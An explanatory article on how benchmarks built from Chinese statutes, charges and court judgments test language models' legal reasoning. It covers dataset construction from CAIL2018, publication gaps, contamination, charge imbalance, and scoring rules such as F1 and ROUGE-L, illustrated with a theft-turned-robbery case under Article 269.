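# How benchmarks built on Chinese statutes and judgments measure legal reasoning

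## Chinese statutes, charges and judgments as test material

A legal benchmark is a fixed set of legal questions with reference answers, which researchers compare with a language model's responses. Benchmarks for mainland China draw mostly on three public sources: the articles of national statutes, the official list of criminal charges, and judgments that courts have posted online. These sources already contain the answers, since each article has a number, each convicted defendant has a named crime, and each judgment ends in a result. Test builders can therefore collect thousands of questions without paying lawyers to write the answers.

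A model may name the right article because the text appeared many times in its training data, or the right crime because certain words in the facts usually go with it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, that a model can reach a legally correct answer through flawed or invalid steps. Checking whether this has happened requires some knowledge of law, starting with what an article is.

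### The parts of a statute

In the strict sense, a law (法律) is a text that the National People's Congress (China's legislature) or its Standing Committee has adopted and the President has promulgated. Administrative regulations from the State Council (the central government) and local regulations from provinces and cities rank below laws.

The Legislation Law, which governs how statutes are made, also governs their layout. Article 65 in the English text that China Daily published as *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) provides for books, chapters and sections, which group the contents, and for articles (条), paragraphs (款) and items (项), which matter in citations. Articles and items are numbered but paragraphs are not, so a reader has to count to find "paragraph 2" of an article. Translations of these terms vary. The China Daily text translates 项 as "subparagraph" and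 uses "item" for 目, a still finer level.

In the Criminal Law, for example, Article 263, on robbery, has one paragraph with eight items, each an aggravating circumstance, such as intruding into a home to rob (item 1) or robbing with a gun (item 7). Article 267, on snatching property openly, has two paragraphs and no items. When the legislature inserts a new article, it keeps the existing numbers and gives the new article a suffix, as with Article 276a on unpaid wages, so a program that splits up statutes has to handle suffixes. Dividing a statute down to the item is worthwhile because the items can affect the sentence. The basic range for robbery is three to ten years in prison, but a robber whose case falls under one of the eight items faces ten years to death. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split the statutes in *CLAW*, a benchmark of Chinese statutory knowledge, down to the item because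 judicial opinions often have to cite at that level.

A citation also needs a date, because "Article 264" can mean different things in different years. Every statute must state when it takes effect, and the legislature publishes the new text whenever it revises one. In 2011 it amended Article 264, the theft article, to add burglary, theft with a weapon and pickpocketing to the ways of committing the crime. An answer key based on today's code may therefore be wrong for a question based on a 2010 judgment.

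Under Article 62 of the Legislation Law, the standard text of a law is the Chinese text published in the Standing Committee's Gazette. Translations can mislead. For example, the English version of Article 264 of the Criminal Law has the phrase "steals or pickpockets with a weapon", which seems to mean that pickpocketing counts only when the thief is armed. Chinese courts treat pickpocketing (扒窃) as a separate ground, whether or not the thief has a weapon.

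### Charges and their elements

A charge (罪名) is the named crime that a defendant is accused or convicted of, such as theft (盗窃罪) or robbery (抢劫罪). The Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the highest prosecuting body, publish the official names, so a computer can check an answer against a closed list.

Each charge has constituent elements, the facts that must all be present for the crime to exist. Theft, under Article 264 in China Daily's English text of the code, *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), requires that someone steal property and that the amount be "relatively large" or another listed circumstance apply, such as burglary or repeated theft. The article gives no figure for "relatively large", but the Supreme People's Court and the Supreme People's Procuratorate set one in a judicial interpretation, a set of rules on how to apply a statute.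 Robbery, under Article 263, has no minimum amount but requires that the offender take property by violence, coercion or another such method.

Now take a simple case. A man in a shop slips a phone into his pocket and walks to the exit. A guard stops him at the door. The man punches the guard and runs. Assume that the phone is worth enough to count as a relatively large amount, and that the punch is a real one. (A thief who merely wrenches his arm free raises a harder question about how much force amounts to violence.)

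Nearly every word in the story points to theft under Article 264, which for the basic offence carries at most three years in prison and sometimes only a fine. But Article 269 deals with thieves who turn violent in order to escape, and it has four elements:

| Element of Article 269 | The phone case |
|---|---|
| A crime of theft, fraud or forcible seizure | He pocketed the phone without paying, and its value meets the threshold |
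| Violence, or a threat of it | He punched the guard |
| At the scene | He did so at the shop door, right after the theft |
| In order to conceal the loot, resist arrest or destroy evidence | He wanted to get away |

When all four conditions hold, the court must convict and punish under Article 263, so the man is guilty of robbery and faces three to ten years in prison. Article 269 has no charge name of its own, so the name "robbery" in a verdict does not show whether the court applied Article 269 or convicted directly under Article 263.

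Zhang Mingkai (张明楷, 2008), in *事后抢劫的共犯*, an article on accomplices, calls this offence after-the-fact robbery or quasi-robbery. He describes it as two acts in a fixed order: a theft, fraud or seizure, and then violence or a threat. The offender already has the property when he uses force, whereas in ordinary robbery force is the means of getting it.

Xiong Jinsong (熊劲松, 2007), in *转化型抢劫罪的立法重构*, uses the label "transformed robbery" and reports the general view that the crime lacks some features of ordinary robbery but is equivalent in substance, and so is punished equally. Xiong thinks the legislature defined the crime too broadly and would limit Article 269 to offenders who actually hold the property when they turn violent. The man with the phone in his pocket meets even that narrower test, so this is a good case for a benchmark because the answer is the same on either side of the dispute.

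The wording is current. According to the legal database PKULAW (2023), the legislature amended the code on 29 December 2023, with effect from 1 March 2024. This change, Amendment XII, was aimed first at punishing bribery more heavily, according to China Justice Observer's *China Enacts Criminal Law Amendment (XII)* (2024). It did not change Articles 263, 264 or 269. The Chinese sentence of Article 269 is the same one that Zhang quoted in 2008.

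Test builders should keep this material apart from Taiwan's. Taiwan has its own criminal code, with ordinary robbery in Article 328 and quasi-robbery in Article 329. Huang Bosheng (黃博聖, 2025), in *準強盜罪和強盜罪有什麼不同？*, explains the difference with almost the same story, in which a thief bags goods in a convenience store and, to avoid arrest, beats a clerk who blocks the way out. In Taiwan, too, the charge depends on whether the taking or the violence came first. Unlike the mainland provision, however, Taiwan's Article 329 covers theft and snatching but not fraud. A model that cites Article 329 for a shop in Shanghai has identified the right legal issue but applied the wrong jurisdiction's law.

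### Why the statute outweighs the precedent

Mainland China has a civil-law system, in which courts decide cases mainly from written statutes. In common-law systems such as those of Hong Kong and the United States, earlier decisions of higher courts are also binding law, and a lawyer may spend most of an argument on them. Xu and colleagues say they chose Chinese law to test models partly because, as a civil-law system, it has a well-defined and structured body of rules to check a model against.

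In 2010 the Supreme People's Court set up a system of guiding cases (指导性案例), decisions that it selects and publishes so that courts across the country apply the law in the same way. Chen Xingliang (陈兴良), in *刑法指导案例裁判要点功能研究*, holds that statutes supply the main rules for conviction and sentencing, and argues that guiding cases are useful because they work out those rules in finer detail than a judicial interpretation can. The number of guiding cases grew slowly. Chen counted 92 by mid-November 2017, only 13 of them criminal, and Xu and colleagues counted 256 by 8 April 2025.

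In two guiding cases on murder, a quarrel over a relationship led to a killing, the lower courts imposed death, and the Supreme People's Court refused to approve the execution. The courts that reheard the cases gave suspended death sentences with limits on later reduction. The statute permitted either outcome, and the published cases indicate which facts should decide between them. In *案例指导制度与故意杀人罪的死刑裁量*, Fu Liqing (付立庆) defends both cases against critics, but holds that guiding cases bind courts only in practice and that the system will work better once they are legally binding.

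A model's answer should take account of any relevant guiding case, as a Chinese judge would be expected to, but it also needs to cite an article of law as its legal basis. Guiding cases are also useful for building tests because each comes with a summary of the facts, the outcome, the question in dispute, the court's reasoning and the relevant articles, which is close to a finished exam question with a model answer. However, a few hundred cases can cover only a small part of the law, and the Supreme People's Court picked them for their usefulness as guidance, which ordinary disputes seldom have.

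### The six parts of a judgment

Researchers who need a large number of documents use ordinary judgments, usually from China Judgments Online (中国裁判文书网), the official national repository of court documents, which holds a selection of court decisions. The repository also contains rulings, mediation statements and other documents, but judgments are the most useful for testing because they contain full reasoning and an enforceable result.

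They also follow a standard form. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *ChJGBench*, a benchmark in which models write parts of judgments, divide the document into six components. If the phone case came to trial, they would run roughly as follows:

- The header identifies the court, the case number, the prosecuting office and the defendant.
- The background tells how the case reached the court, what the prosecutors allege and how the defence responds.
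- The findings of fact set out what the court accepts as having happened: the pocketed phone, the guard at the door, the punch.
- The reasoning explains why those facts amount to robbery, with the articles, and deals with anything that bears on the sentence, such as a confession.
- The disposition gives the verdict, the prison term and the fine.
- The footer carries the judges' names and the date.

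This division makes a judgment easy to turn into a test. Hu, Kong and colleagues give the model the header, background and findings of fact, and ask it to write the reasoning and the disposition. They drop the footer because it is formulaic. A simpler test can give the model only the findings of fact and ask for the charge, which is stated in the disposition, or for the relevant articles of law, which are cited in the reasoning.

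None of these designs requires the model to find the facts, because a judge has already settled them by the time a judgment reaches a benchmark. In the phone case, the trial court might have had to resolve conflicting testimony from a guard, who remembered a punch, and the defendant, who remembered a stumble.

### Rule, facts, conclusion

Lawyers in civil-law countries describe the reasoning section with a pattern from logic, the syllogism. A general rule is the major premise, the facts of the case are the minor premise, and the conclusion follows from the two. For the phone case, write U for the underlying crime, V for the violence, S for "at the scene", P for the purpose of escape, and R for conviction as robbery. The rule in Article 269 is then

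U ∧ V ∧ S ∧ P → R

where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". The facts establish U, V, S and P, so R follows. If any one of them fails, this rule yields nothing.

In practice, the last step is easier than finding the rule or deciding whether a messy set of events satisfies words like "violence" or "at the scene". Judges also tend to start with the facts rather than the rule. Xu and colleagues write that a Chinese judge reasons from the basic facts, identifies the specific provisions and then reaches a ruling.

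Several rules lead to the same conclusion, R. Article 263 leads to R when someone takes property by force, and the second paragraph of Article 267 does so when someone snatches property while armed. Article 269 also leads to R. A scorer who sees only the answer "robbery" therefore cannot tell which rule the model used, or whether it used one.

### Four things to test

The same shop and the same phone can serve to test quite different abilities, depending on what the model has in front of it.

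Asking a model to recite Article 269, or to give its number when shown the text, tests memory of the statute, with no case facts to consider. Giving the model the story and a searchable collection of statutes, then asking which articles apply, tests retrieval. A good system should find Article 269 as well as the more obvious Article 264. Retrieval can also mean finding past cases with similar facts. Giving the model the story and the text of all three articles, then asking whether the facts satisfy the elements and what crime results, tests application, because the model doesn't have to recall or find the law.

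Legal reasoning is sound when it uses the law that governs the case and is in force, matches each legal element to the facts, and reaches a conclusion that follows. To judge this, someone has to read the model's whole argument, not just its answer.

Finding, memorising and applying a provision are separate abilities. A search engine may retrieve Article 269 without being able to apply it, and a law student with an open code book may apply it well without having memorised it. Xu and colleagues maintain that accurate knowledge of the provisions is the foundation and that errors there undermine all later reasoning. This is plausible for a model working unaided, but less clear for one that can look things up, provided that it finds the right article. According to Hu, Liu and colleagues, LexEval, a broad Chinese legal benchmark, sorts its tasks into memorisation, understanding, logical inference,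 discrimination, generation and ethics. Their own survey separates the result from the process that led to it, which a verdict alone does not show.

Suppose a model answers the phone case with "Robbery, because he took the phone by force." The charge is the one the court would enter, but the explanation is false. He took the phone without touching anyone and used force only afterwards, against a guard who was trying to stop him. A test that compares only the charge gives this answer full marks. A test that also compares articles may show that Article 269 is missing, but a model trained on many judgments that cite Articles 263 and 269 together can list both and still misdescribe what happened.

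A model that has learned to predict "robbery" from "phone" and "violence" will wrongly do so in two variations of this case. If the man leaves unnoticed and punches the guard when the guard recognises him in the street the next day, the violence no longer occurs at the scene of the theft. Article 269 does not apply, so the man has committed theft, and the injury to the guard is a separate matter. If a stranger who had no part in the theft throws the punch at the shop door, acting entirely on his own account, he has not committed after-the-fact robbery on Zhang's analysis, because the theft was someone else's.

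## Turning court judgments into test questions

A judgment-prediction test gives a model the facts of a decided case and asks what the court decided. The best-known Chinese dataset for this task is CAIL2018, named after the 2018 Chinese AI and Law challenge. Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) present it as the first large-scale Chinese dataset for judgment prediction. One member of the team worked at the Supreme People's Court.

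The systems first tested on CAIL2018 were small text classifiers that predate today's large language models. Its weaknesses are still worth knowing because later test builders have followed much the same procedure.

### From documents to questions

The team started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online. They kept only the judgments and used the findings of fact from each one as the question. They extracted the charge, the articles of law and the prison term with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text in a fixed form. In their example, a defendant named Hu is convicted of intentional injury under Article 234 and sentenced to 12 months.

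If the phone case from the previous section were in the dataset, the question would be a paragraph about the pocketed phone, the guard and the punch. The answer key might be "robbery; Articles 263 and 269; 40 months".

Extraction takes little work, but small mistakes in it produce wrong answer keys. A pattern that ends at the character 条 drops the suffix and turns Article 276a into Article 276, which is a different crime. A key that records only the article omits the item, which can decide the sentencing range in a robbery case.

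The team then removed three kinds of material:

| Removed | Reason | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with several defendants | They make prediction much harder | Most questions about accomplices |
| Charges and articles that appear fewer than 30 times | Too rare | Crimes such as jailbreak or insulting the national flag |
| The first 102 articles of the Criminal Law | Not tied to particular charges | General rules on matters such as self-defence, attempt and confession |

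The last filter matters because judges routinely use the general rules. If the man with the phone confessed, the court could cite Article 67 and give him a shorter sentence. The answer key would then contain the shorter sentence but not the article that explains it.

Filtering removed more than half of the original documents and left a dataset with 2,676,075 cases, 183 articles and 202 charges. A later dataset, CAIL-Long, has 1,129,053 criminal cases and adds 1,099,605 civil ones, according to *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022).

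### Which judgments reach the public

Test builders can only use the decisions that courts put online. Courts have uploaded decisions since 2014, but Yicai Global's *Legal Experts Call for China Court Records System to Be Improved* lists exceptions for state secrets, personal privacy, minors and cases that end in mediation. A test built from these decisions will therefore contain few young offenders and few mediated disputes.

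Courts also leave out many cases that they could publish. Wu and Yang, in *Missing Cases in China’s Courts*, describe a way to estimate how many. Each division of a court numbers its cases in order, so the published numbers give a clue to the total. Statisticians in the Second World War used the same idea to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If k judgments are visible and the highest case number among them is m, the estimated total is

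N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Suppose a court has published 60 criminal judgments from one year, and the highest case number among them is 120. The researchers would estimate 121 cases in total, so about half are online. When they compared their estimates with 110 known totals, the median error was 4.1% for criminal cases and 9.5% for civil and administrative ones.

By this measure, courts published about 68% of criminal cases from 2013 to 2018, 57% of administrative cases and 40% of civil cases. These figures are generous because they include cases with only part of the record online. Coverage was also often much thinner in Xinjiang and Tibet than on the coast, so a national score may be weak evidence of how a model handles cases from those regions.

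CAIL2018 dates from the period when the site was growing. Publication fell sharply after 2020, as the Supreme People's Court acknowledged in a statement translated in Pekingnology's *China's highest court defends restricting online publication of effective judgments* (2023). The court cited poor search tools, harm to people named in the documents, and security risks from mass downloading. Uploads have since partly recovered. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reported in December 2024 that the number of new verdicts online had almost doubled in a year. In March 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun (张军), reported a 2025 figure to the legislature that was 13.3% higher than the previous year's.

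| Year | Documents published online |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 million |
| 2021 | 14.9 million |
| 2022 | 10.4 million |
| 2023 (to 22 December) | 5.1 million |
| 2024 | about 9.7 million (worked out from the 2025 growth rate) |
| 2025 | 11.0 million |

Courts have removed old judgments too. ChinaFile cites a media report that officials took down at least 11 million cases in three months of early 2021, though they may have reposted some. Wu and Yang report that more than 600,000 criminal judgments disappeared between 2020 and 2021, and describe the deletions as somewhat ad hoc rather than systematically political. The pattern is clearer for state-security cases. Dui Hua, a human rights group, says that courts stopped posting them in mid-2021 and that the existing ones then disappeared from the site.

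The judgments that replace the missing ones may also be unusual. In early 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that the Supreme People's Court had pledged to require publication of all rulings that could warn or educate the public. The court has also built a smaller public collection, the People's Courts Case Database, which held over 5,300 cases by early 2026. These cases are attractive to test builders because the court has reviewed them. However, a case that makes a good lesson is probably clearer than the average case, so a model may do better on this collection than it would on a court's daily work.

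Two researchers who download "all theft judgments" in different years can get quite different collections. A dataset should come with its download date and a count of cases by court, year and charge.

### Facts written after the decision

The judge who wrote the findings of fact had already heard the case and usually knew how it would end. A judge who has settled on robbery may write that the man punched the guard "in order to resist arrest", which is almost the wording of Article 269, while one who has settled on theft may write that he pushed past the guard on his way out. In either version, a model can get the charge right by matching phrases. The question also doesn't test whether the model can ignore irrelevant details that the judge left out.

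*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) raises the related objection that judges usually finalise the facts only when they reach a judgment, so a litigant who wants a forecast does not have them yet. Its benchmark, LFPBench, starts from the evidence instead and covers 657 first-instance civil cases of ten types, including inheritance, house leases and unpaid wages.

One case concerns a restaurant that rented its premises. The landlord claimed 142,082.15 yuan and said that the tenant was still there on 7 July 2023. The tenant produced an application to close the restaurant and a chat record as evidence that it had left on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June, but awarded only 35,752.06 yuan. The court's facts already resolve the dispute over dates, so a model has to decide whom to believe only if it is given the evidence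 instead.

For each of the plaintiff's claims, the model predicts whether the court will support it fully, partly or not at all. Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of input: the evidence alone, the evidence plus facts that the model had first predicted from it, and the facts found by the court. The models also saw the claims each time. These are the results for the four general-purpose models, all from 2024:

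| Model | Evidence alone | With predicted facts | Court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67% | 51.47% | 55.77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80% | 52.58% | 56.44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09% | 48.10% | 49.45% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31% | 40.49% | 40.18% |
| Average | 46.72% | 48.16% | 50.46% |

Removing the court's facts lowered the models' scores by 3.74 percentage points on average. (The paper gives the drop as 7.42%, which is relative to the higher score.) Predicting the facts first recovered a little over a third of the loss. All of these scores are low, since answering "fully supported" every time would score 38.7%. Two smaller models trained on legal text scored below that with each of the three inputs.

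The two strongest models lost more than five points without the court's facts, while the weakest lost nothing. This suggests that a model must be fairly capable to use what the judge wrote. The court's facts added 5.9 points in cases where the defendant had not submitted evidence but only 2.3 points where the defendant had, even though one might expect them to help most when the two sides' evidence conflicts.

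When questions started from evidence and both sides had submitted some, the models tended to favour the side whose evidence came last. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 1.84% of these cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.40% when the defendant's did. The plaintiff actually lost completely in 17.18% of them. Anyone building a test from evidence should run each case in both orders.

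LFPBench does not settle whether judges shape the facts to fit the verdict. The court's facts might help because they contain more information, because they resolve disputes, or because they hint at the result, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues also took the evidence lists from the judgments, so the same judge had already summarised the evidence. A cleaner test would use the parties' pre-trial filings, but these are seldom public. LFPBench also has no criminal cases, so the size of the effect on predicted charges is unknown.

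### Few acquittals and few rare crimes

Chinese criminal courts almost always convict. They acquitted 294 defendants in 2025, according to Zhang Jun. The Supreme People's Court's *最高人民法院公布2026年前三季度司法审判工作主要数据* (2026) gives 955,700 defendants with final judgments in the first nine months of 2026, down 10.18% from about 1.06 million in the same months of 2025. Fewer than three defendants in 10,000 were therefore acquitted in 2025, and a random sample of 1,000 defendants would probably include no acquittals.

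Weak prosecutions often end before a court issues a judgment that could be turned into a test question. In 2025, Chinese courts let prosecutors withdraw charges against 1,235 people, over four times the number acquitted. These cases were the most likely to have a missing or unproven element of the offense.

In CAIL2018, models must name the charges of which the defendant was convicted. A model can therefore assume guilt in every case without lowering its score. Such a test cannot show whether the model would notice a missing element of the offense unless the builder adds invented acquittal cases.

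The convictions are also spread very unevenly across charges. The ten most common charges in CAIL2018 cover 79.0% of the cases, and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. In 2025, Chinese courts concluded about 232,000 first-instance cases of dangerous driving and 151,200 of theft, which together make up over a third of the 1.056 million criminal cases reported in People's Daily Online's *2023年1月至今年9月，全国法院收案1.66亿件、结案1.61亿件* (2026).

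Suppose a test set has 100 cases, of which 50 are theft, 40 are dangerous driving, and the other 10 are one each of ten rarer charges. A classifier that knows only theft and dangerous driving gets those 90 cases right and the other 10 wrong, so its accuracy is 90%.

Now calculate recall for each charge separately, meaning the share of cases with that charge that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is 1 for theft, 1 for dangerous driving and 0 for each of the other ten. The average over the 12 charges, called macro-recall, is

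(1 + 1 + 10 × 0) / 12 = 16.7%

A second classifier might recognise all 12 charges but mislabel 10 of the theft cases. Its macro-recall is (0.8 + 11) / 12, or 98.3%, but its accuracy is 90%, the same as that of the first classifier, which never learned most of the charges.

Xiao and colleagues saw something similar with the first systems they tried on CAIL2018. A neural network had 97.6% accuracy on charges but a macro-recall of only 21.4%. An older method based on word counts had 94.0% accuracy and a macro-recall of 56.2%. Which system was better depends on whether one cares about the typical case or the whole range of crimes.

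The competition entrants worked hard on this problem, for instance by showing their models the rare charges more often in training. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports the results as F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of a model's answers that are right. The top team scored 0.962 on charges when every case counted equally and 0.836 when every charge did, so the gap had shrunk but not closed.

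Zhong and colleagues name theft and robbery as a pair of charges that models easily confuse. Imbalance in the number of cases makes the confusion worse, because theft was the second most common charge in 2025 and robbery was not among the top ten. A classifier that can't tell which of the two applies is therefore right more often if it predicts theft, although that prediction is wrong in the phone case.

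Averaging over charges, however, makes the score sensitive to single answers on rare charges. In the example above, one such answer moves macro-recall by more than eight points, so luck can easily decide which model comes first. A benchmark that reports on rare charges needs enough cases of each, even if its builders have to choose them deliberately and the sample no longer reflects the courts' real workload.

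### Judgments the model has already read

A published judgment contains both the question and the answer. If the judgment was in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may reproduce the verdict from memory, and its score will look like successful prediction.

There is good reason to suspect that models have seen Chinese judgments in training. The Supreme People's Court complained in 2023 that companies had downloaded documents in bulk and turned them into legal search, credit-checking and AI products. Those copies remain even if a judgment is taken off the official site. CAIL2018 is a particular risk because its cases have been available for years with the answers attached. It is hard to say how much memorization contributes to any one score, since developers rarely disclose exactly what they trained on.

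The organisers of the 2018 competition waited until every team had confirmed its final model, then collected 35,922 newly published judgments for the last round, so that no model could have trained on them.

The same idea works for a language model if every test judgment became public after the model's training cutoff. But the protection is temporary, because the next model may have been trained on the same judgments. A model with web access could also look up the case, so the tester has to switch off search or block the sites that carry judgments.

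Comparing scores on old and new judgments can help reveal memorisation, but a drop on the new ones has other possible causes. The mix of crimes changes, sometimes quickly. Cases of assisting online crime, for example, fell by 62% in 2025. The law may have changed too. A fair comparison therefore matches old and new cases by charge and leaves out articles that the legislature amended in between.

Test builders need to identify and date each judgment. Caixin's *Beijing Orders Courts to Stop Redacting Judicial Identities in Online Rulings* (2026) reports that courts in several regions had begun to hide case numbers and judges' names, and that the Supreme People's Court told them to stop in January 2026. Without a case number, test builders will struggle to spot duplicates or find out whether a higher court later changed the result.

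### One court's answer

Even an answer key extracted perfectly from a judgment contains only what one court decided. That decision may or may not be the correct answer, depending on what the question asks.

Official figures suggest that higher courts seldom change civil judgments or send them back. Feng (2026), in *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*, reports that parties appealed in 2.88% of first-instance civil and commercial cases in 2025. Of the civil judgments that had taken effect, courts changed or sent back 0.16% in 2023, 0.13% in 2024 and 0.09% in 2025, according to People's Daily Online. If these rates measured how often judgments are wrong, nearly all answer keys taken from judgments would be correct.

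These figures are a poor measure of error, however. A party may accept a wrong judgment because an appeal costs too much or seems hopeless. The same People's Daily Online article reports that the Supreme People's Court itself admits the figures do not match the public's sense of how fair the courts are. Courts change judgments far more often when prosecutors formally challenge them. In 2025 they heard 8,728 such cases and changed the result in 3,992 (46%). Prosecutors presumably pick cases they expect to win, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary judgments, but it does show that a seemingly settled judgment can be changed when someone with the means to contest it does so. Retrials also cleared 39 wrongly convicted people that year, and any dataset that includes their original judgments lists "guilty" as the correct answer.

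Courts can also disagree without anyone correcting them. In its 2023 statement, the Supreme People's Court relayed judges' complaints that the country's more than 3,500 courts apply the law differently to similar issues. If a thief only wrenches his arm free from the guard, as in the earlier example, one court might call that violence and convict him of robbery, while another might convict him of theft. The benchmark treats whichever judgment its builder happened to download as the right answer, and a model that argues well for the other view gets no credit.

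Prison terms are the hardest part of the answer key to defend. The phone case carries three to ten years, and one judge might reasonably give four years where another would give five. Zhong and colleagues note that judges weigh many factors, such as the defendant's age and the amount of money involved. Some of these may be missing from the findings of fact, since personal details usually appear in another part of the judgment. The best team in 2018 scored 77.70 out of 100 on prison terms, under a scheme that gave partial credit for near misses. Some of its errors may have come from ordinary differences between judges, which legal skill would not predict.

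For charges and articles, lawyers can check a sample of the answer keys against the statute, remove cases that a higher court overturned, and accept more than one answer where courts are divided. For prison terms, it makes more sense to score whether the model's answer is within the lawful range and close to what courts gave in similar cases, because requiring the exact number of months mostly tests how well the model guesses a particular judge's habits.

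## Scoring answers by matching them to a key

When questions have an answer key, a program can grade thousands of responses without a lawyer reading any of them. It extracts the answer from each response, compares it with the key and calculates a score from how well they agree. The broad Chinese legal test suites rely almost entirely on this method. A suite is a set of separate tests, called tasks, each with its own questions and scoring rule.

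### What the suites ask

In *LawBench*, Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested 51 models on 20 tasks. They sorted the tasks into three levels adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to rank learning goals. Two tasks test memory: reciting an article of law given its number, and answering basic questions from JEC-QA, a dataset drawn from China's national judicial examination. Ten test understanding of legal text, with tasks such as proofreading, summarising news and picking out names. The other eight are classed as "applying" and include predicting articles, charges and prison terms from the facts of CAIL2018 cases.

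Some "applying" tasks involve less application than the label suggests. In charge prediction, for example, the model receives both the facts and the number of the applicable article. In the phone case, a prompt that mentions Article 263 already reveals that the charge is robbery. Article prediction is harder because the model has to know the articles and decide which of them fit the facts.

LexEval, by Li, Ai and colleagues (2024), is larger, with 23 tasks and 14,150 questions. Its builders paid 18 legal experts 70 US cents for each approved question and took the rest from older datasets and exams. Four tasks require the model to write text, and the other 19 are multiple-choice. The memory tasks cover legal concepts, the content of articles, and how the law has changed over time. GPT-4, the best of the 38 models overall, got only 14% on the task about changes in the law. LexEval is still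 in use. *PoliLegalLM* (2026), a report on a legal language model, describes it with the same tasks and metrics.

*LAiW* (Dai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) arranges 14 tasks to follow the legal syllogism. At the first level, the model gathers the premises, for instance by recommending articles of law or spotting elements in the facts. At the second, it draws simple conclusions, such as a charge or a prison term. At the third, it writes a court's reasoning, explains a case or advises a client. *LAiW* calls the first level "basic information retrieval", but the model has nothing to search and mostly extracts information from a text it is given.

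All 8,385 questions in *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) are multiple-choice. They were built from recent exams and court cases with the help of a language model, and law students reviewed them. The suite has seven dimensions, some unusual for a legal benchmark, such as legal ethics and the effect of law on society.

In the terms used earlier, the tasks divide roughly like this:

| Suite | Memory | Retrieval | Application |
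|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench | Reciting articles, basic knowledge questions | None | Predicting articles, charges and prison terms; exam cases; adding up the money in a crime; legal advice |
| LexEval | Concepts, rules, changes in the law | Identifying a similar case, in multiple-choice form | Predicting charges, articles and penalties; multi-step exam questions; legal calculation |
| LAiW | No task of its own; part of the exam questions | Recommending articles and matching similar cases, both in multiple-choice form | Predicting charges, prison terms and civil outcomes; writing reasoning; legal advice |
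| LexGenius | Questions on understanding provisions | None | Legal reasoning, legal application, judicial practice |

The retrieval column has few entries because none of the four suites includes a collection of statutes for the model to search. Fei and colleagues left out case retrieval because the documents were too long for most models in 2023.

### Finding the answer in the response

Models rarely reply with a bare answer, so the program needs rules for extracting one. For article prediction, LawBench splits the response at the Chinese list comma (、), converts Chinese numerals to digits and keeps the first number in each piece. "第二百六十三条、第二百六十九条" correctly becomes {263, 269}. But if the model joins the two articles with 和 ("and"), both numbers fall into one piece and the program keeps only 263. The rule also turns Article 276a into 276, a mistake that can also occur in an answer key.

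LawBench extracts charges by searching the response for every charge on its list. A model that writes "this is robbery, not theft" is therefore counted as giving two answers, one of them wrong. It scores lower than a model that writes only "robbery", although its response shows more of the legal thinking a lawyer would want to see. Scoring is more generous when the task is to calculate the money involved in a crime. Because models often write out their working, LawBench accepts a response if any number in it matches the key.

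LawBench also reports how often the program finds no answer. A low score may result from poor legal knowledge, or only from responses that don't follow the requested format. Test builders should read a sample of the rejected responses before deciding which is the cause.

### Accuracy and F1

Accuracy is the simplest score:

accuracy = correct answers / all questions

Matching answers to a key suits multiple-choice questions, but the meaning of the score depends on the wrong options. LexEval took the correct articles for each case from CAIL2018 and drew the wrong options at random from irrelevant articles. For the phone case, a model might have to choose between an article on robbery and articles on bribery, drug smuggling and forged invoices. It could answer correctly without distinguishing Article 264 from Article 269.

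LawBench also takes its article questions from CAIL2018 but has the model name the articles itself. Here are the scores of three of the models that both teams tested:

| Model | LawBench, naming articles (F1) | LexEval, choosing articles (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 44.6% | 83.9% |
| ChatGPT | 29.5% | 60.3% |

GPT-4 scores eight points higher than Qwen when the models must name the articles, and almost 16 points lower when they choose from a list. These results come from two suites that use different samples and possibly different versions of the models, so the format may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a buyer who looked at only one suite would pick a different model depending on the suite.

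F1, the metric in the middle column, is for questions with several correct answers. Let K be the set of articles in the key and A the set in the model's answer. For each question, precision and recall are then:

precision = |K ∩ A| / |A|

recall = |K ∩ A| / |K|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The bars mean "number of articles in", and K ∩ A is the set of articles that appear in both. In the phone case, the key is {263, 269}. Here are four possible answers:

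| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {263, 264} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| {263} | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| {269} | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| {263, 264, 269} | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |

The first answer gets half marks although it omits Article 269, the only rule that turns this theft into robbery. F1 weights every article equally, even though Article 269 decides the case. It also gives {263} and {269} the same score, though {263} suggests that the model mistook the case for ordinary robbery and {269} suggests that it recognized that the theft had become robbery. The model that lists every article a property crime might involve scores highest.

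A test builder can partly fix this by marking the governing authority in each key and reporting separately how often models cite it. The citation rate still does not show whether a model understood the article, because a model can cite the right article but misread it, or reach the right answer using the wrong authority.

### Text overlap

When the answer is a passage of text, the suites mostly use ROUGE-L, a metric that researchers designed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of characters or words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has length L, the key has length k and the response has length r, the usual form of the score is

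ROUGE-L = 2L / (k + r)

Take the first paragraph of Article 20 of the Criminal Law, on self-defence. It ends by providing that a person who injures an attacker in order to stop an unlawful attack does not bear criminal responsibility (不负刑事责任). The paragraph has 72 Chinese characters, leaving out punctuation. Suppose a model recites it perfectly except for the last 不, "not". The response has 71 characters, all of them in the right order, so its score is

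2 × 71 / (72 + 71) = 0.993

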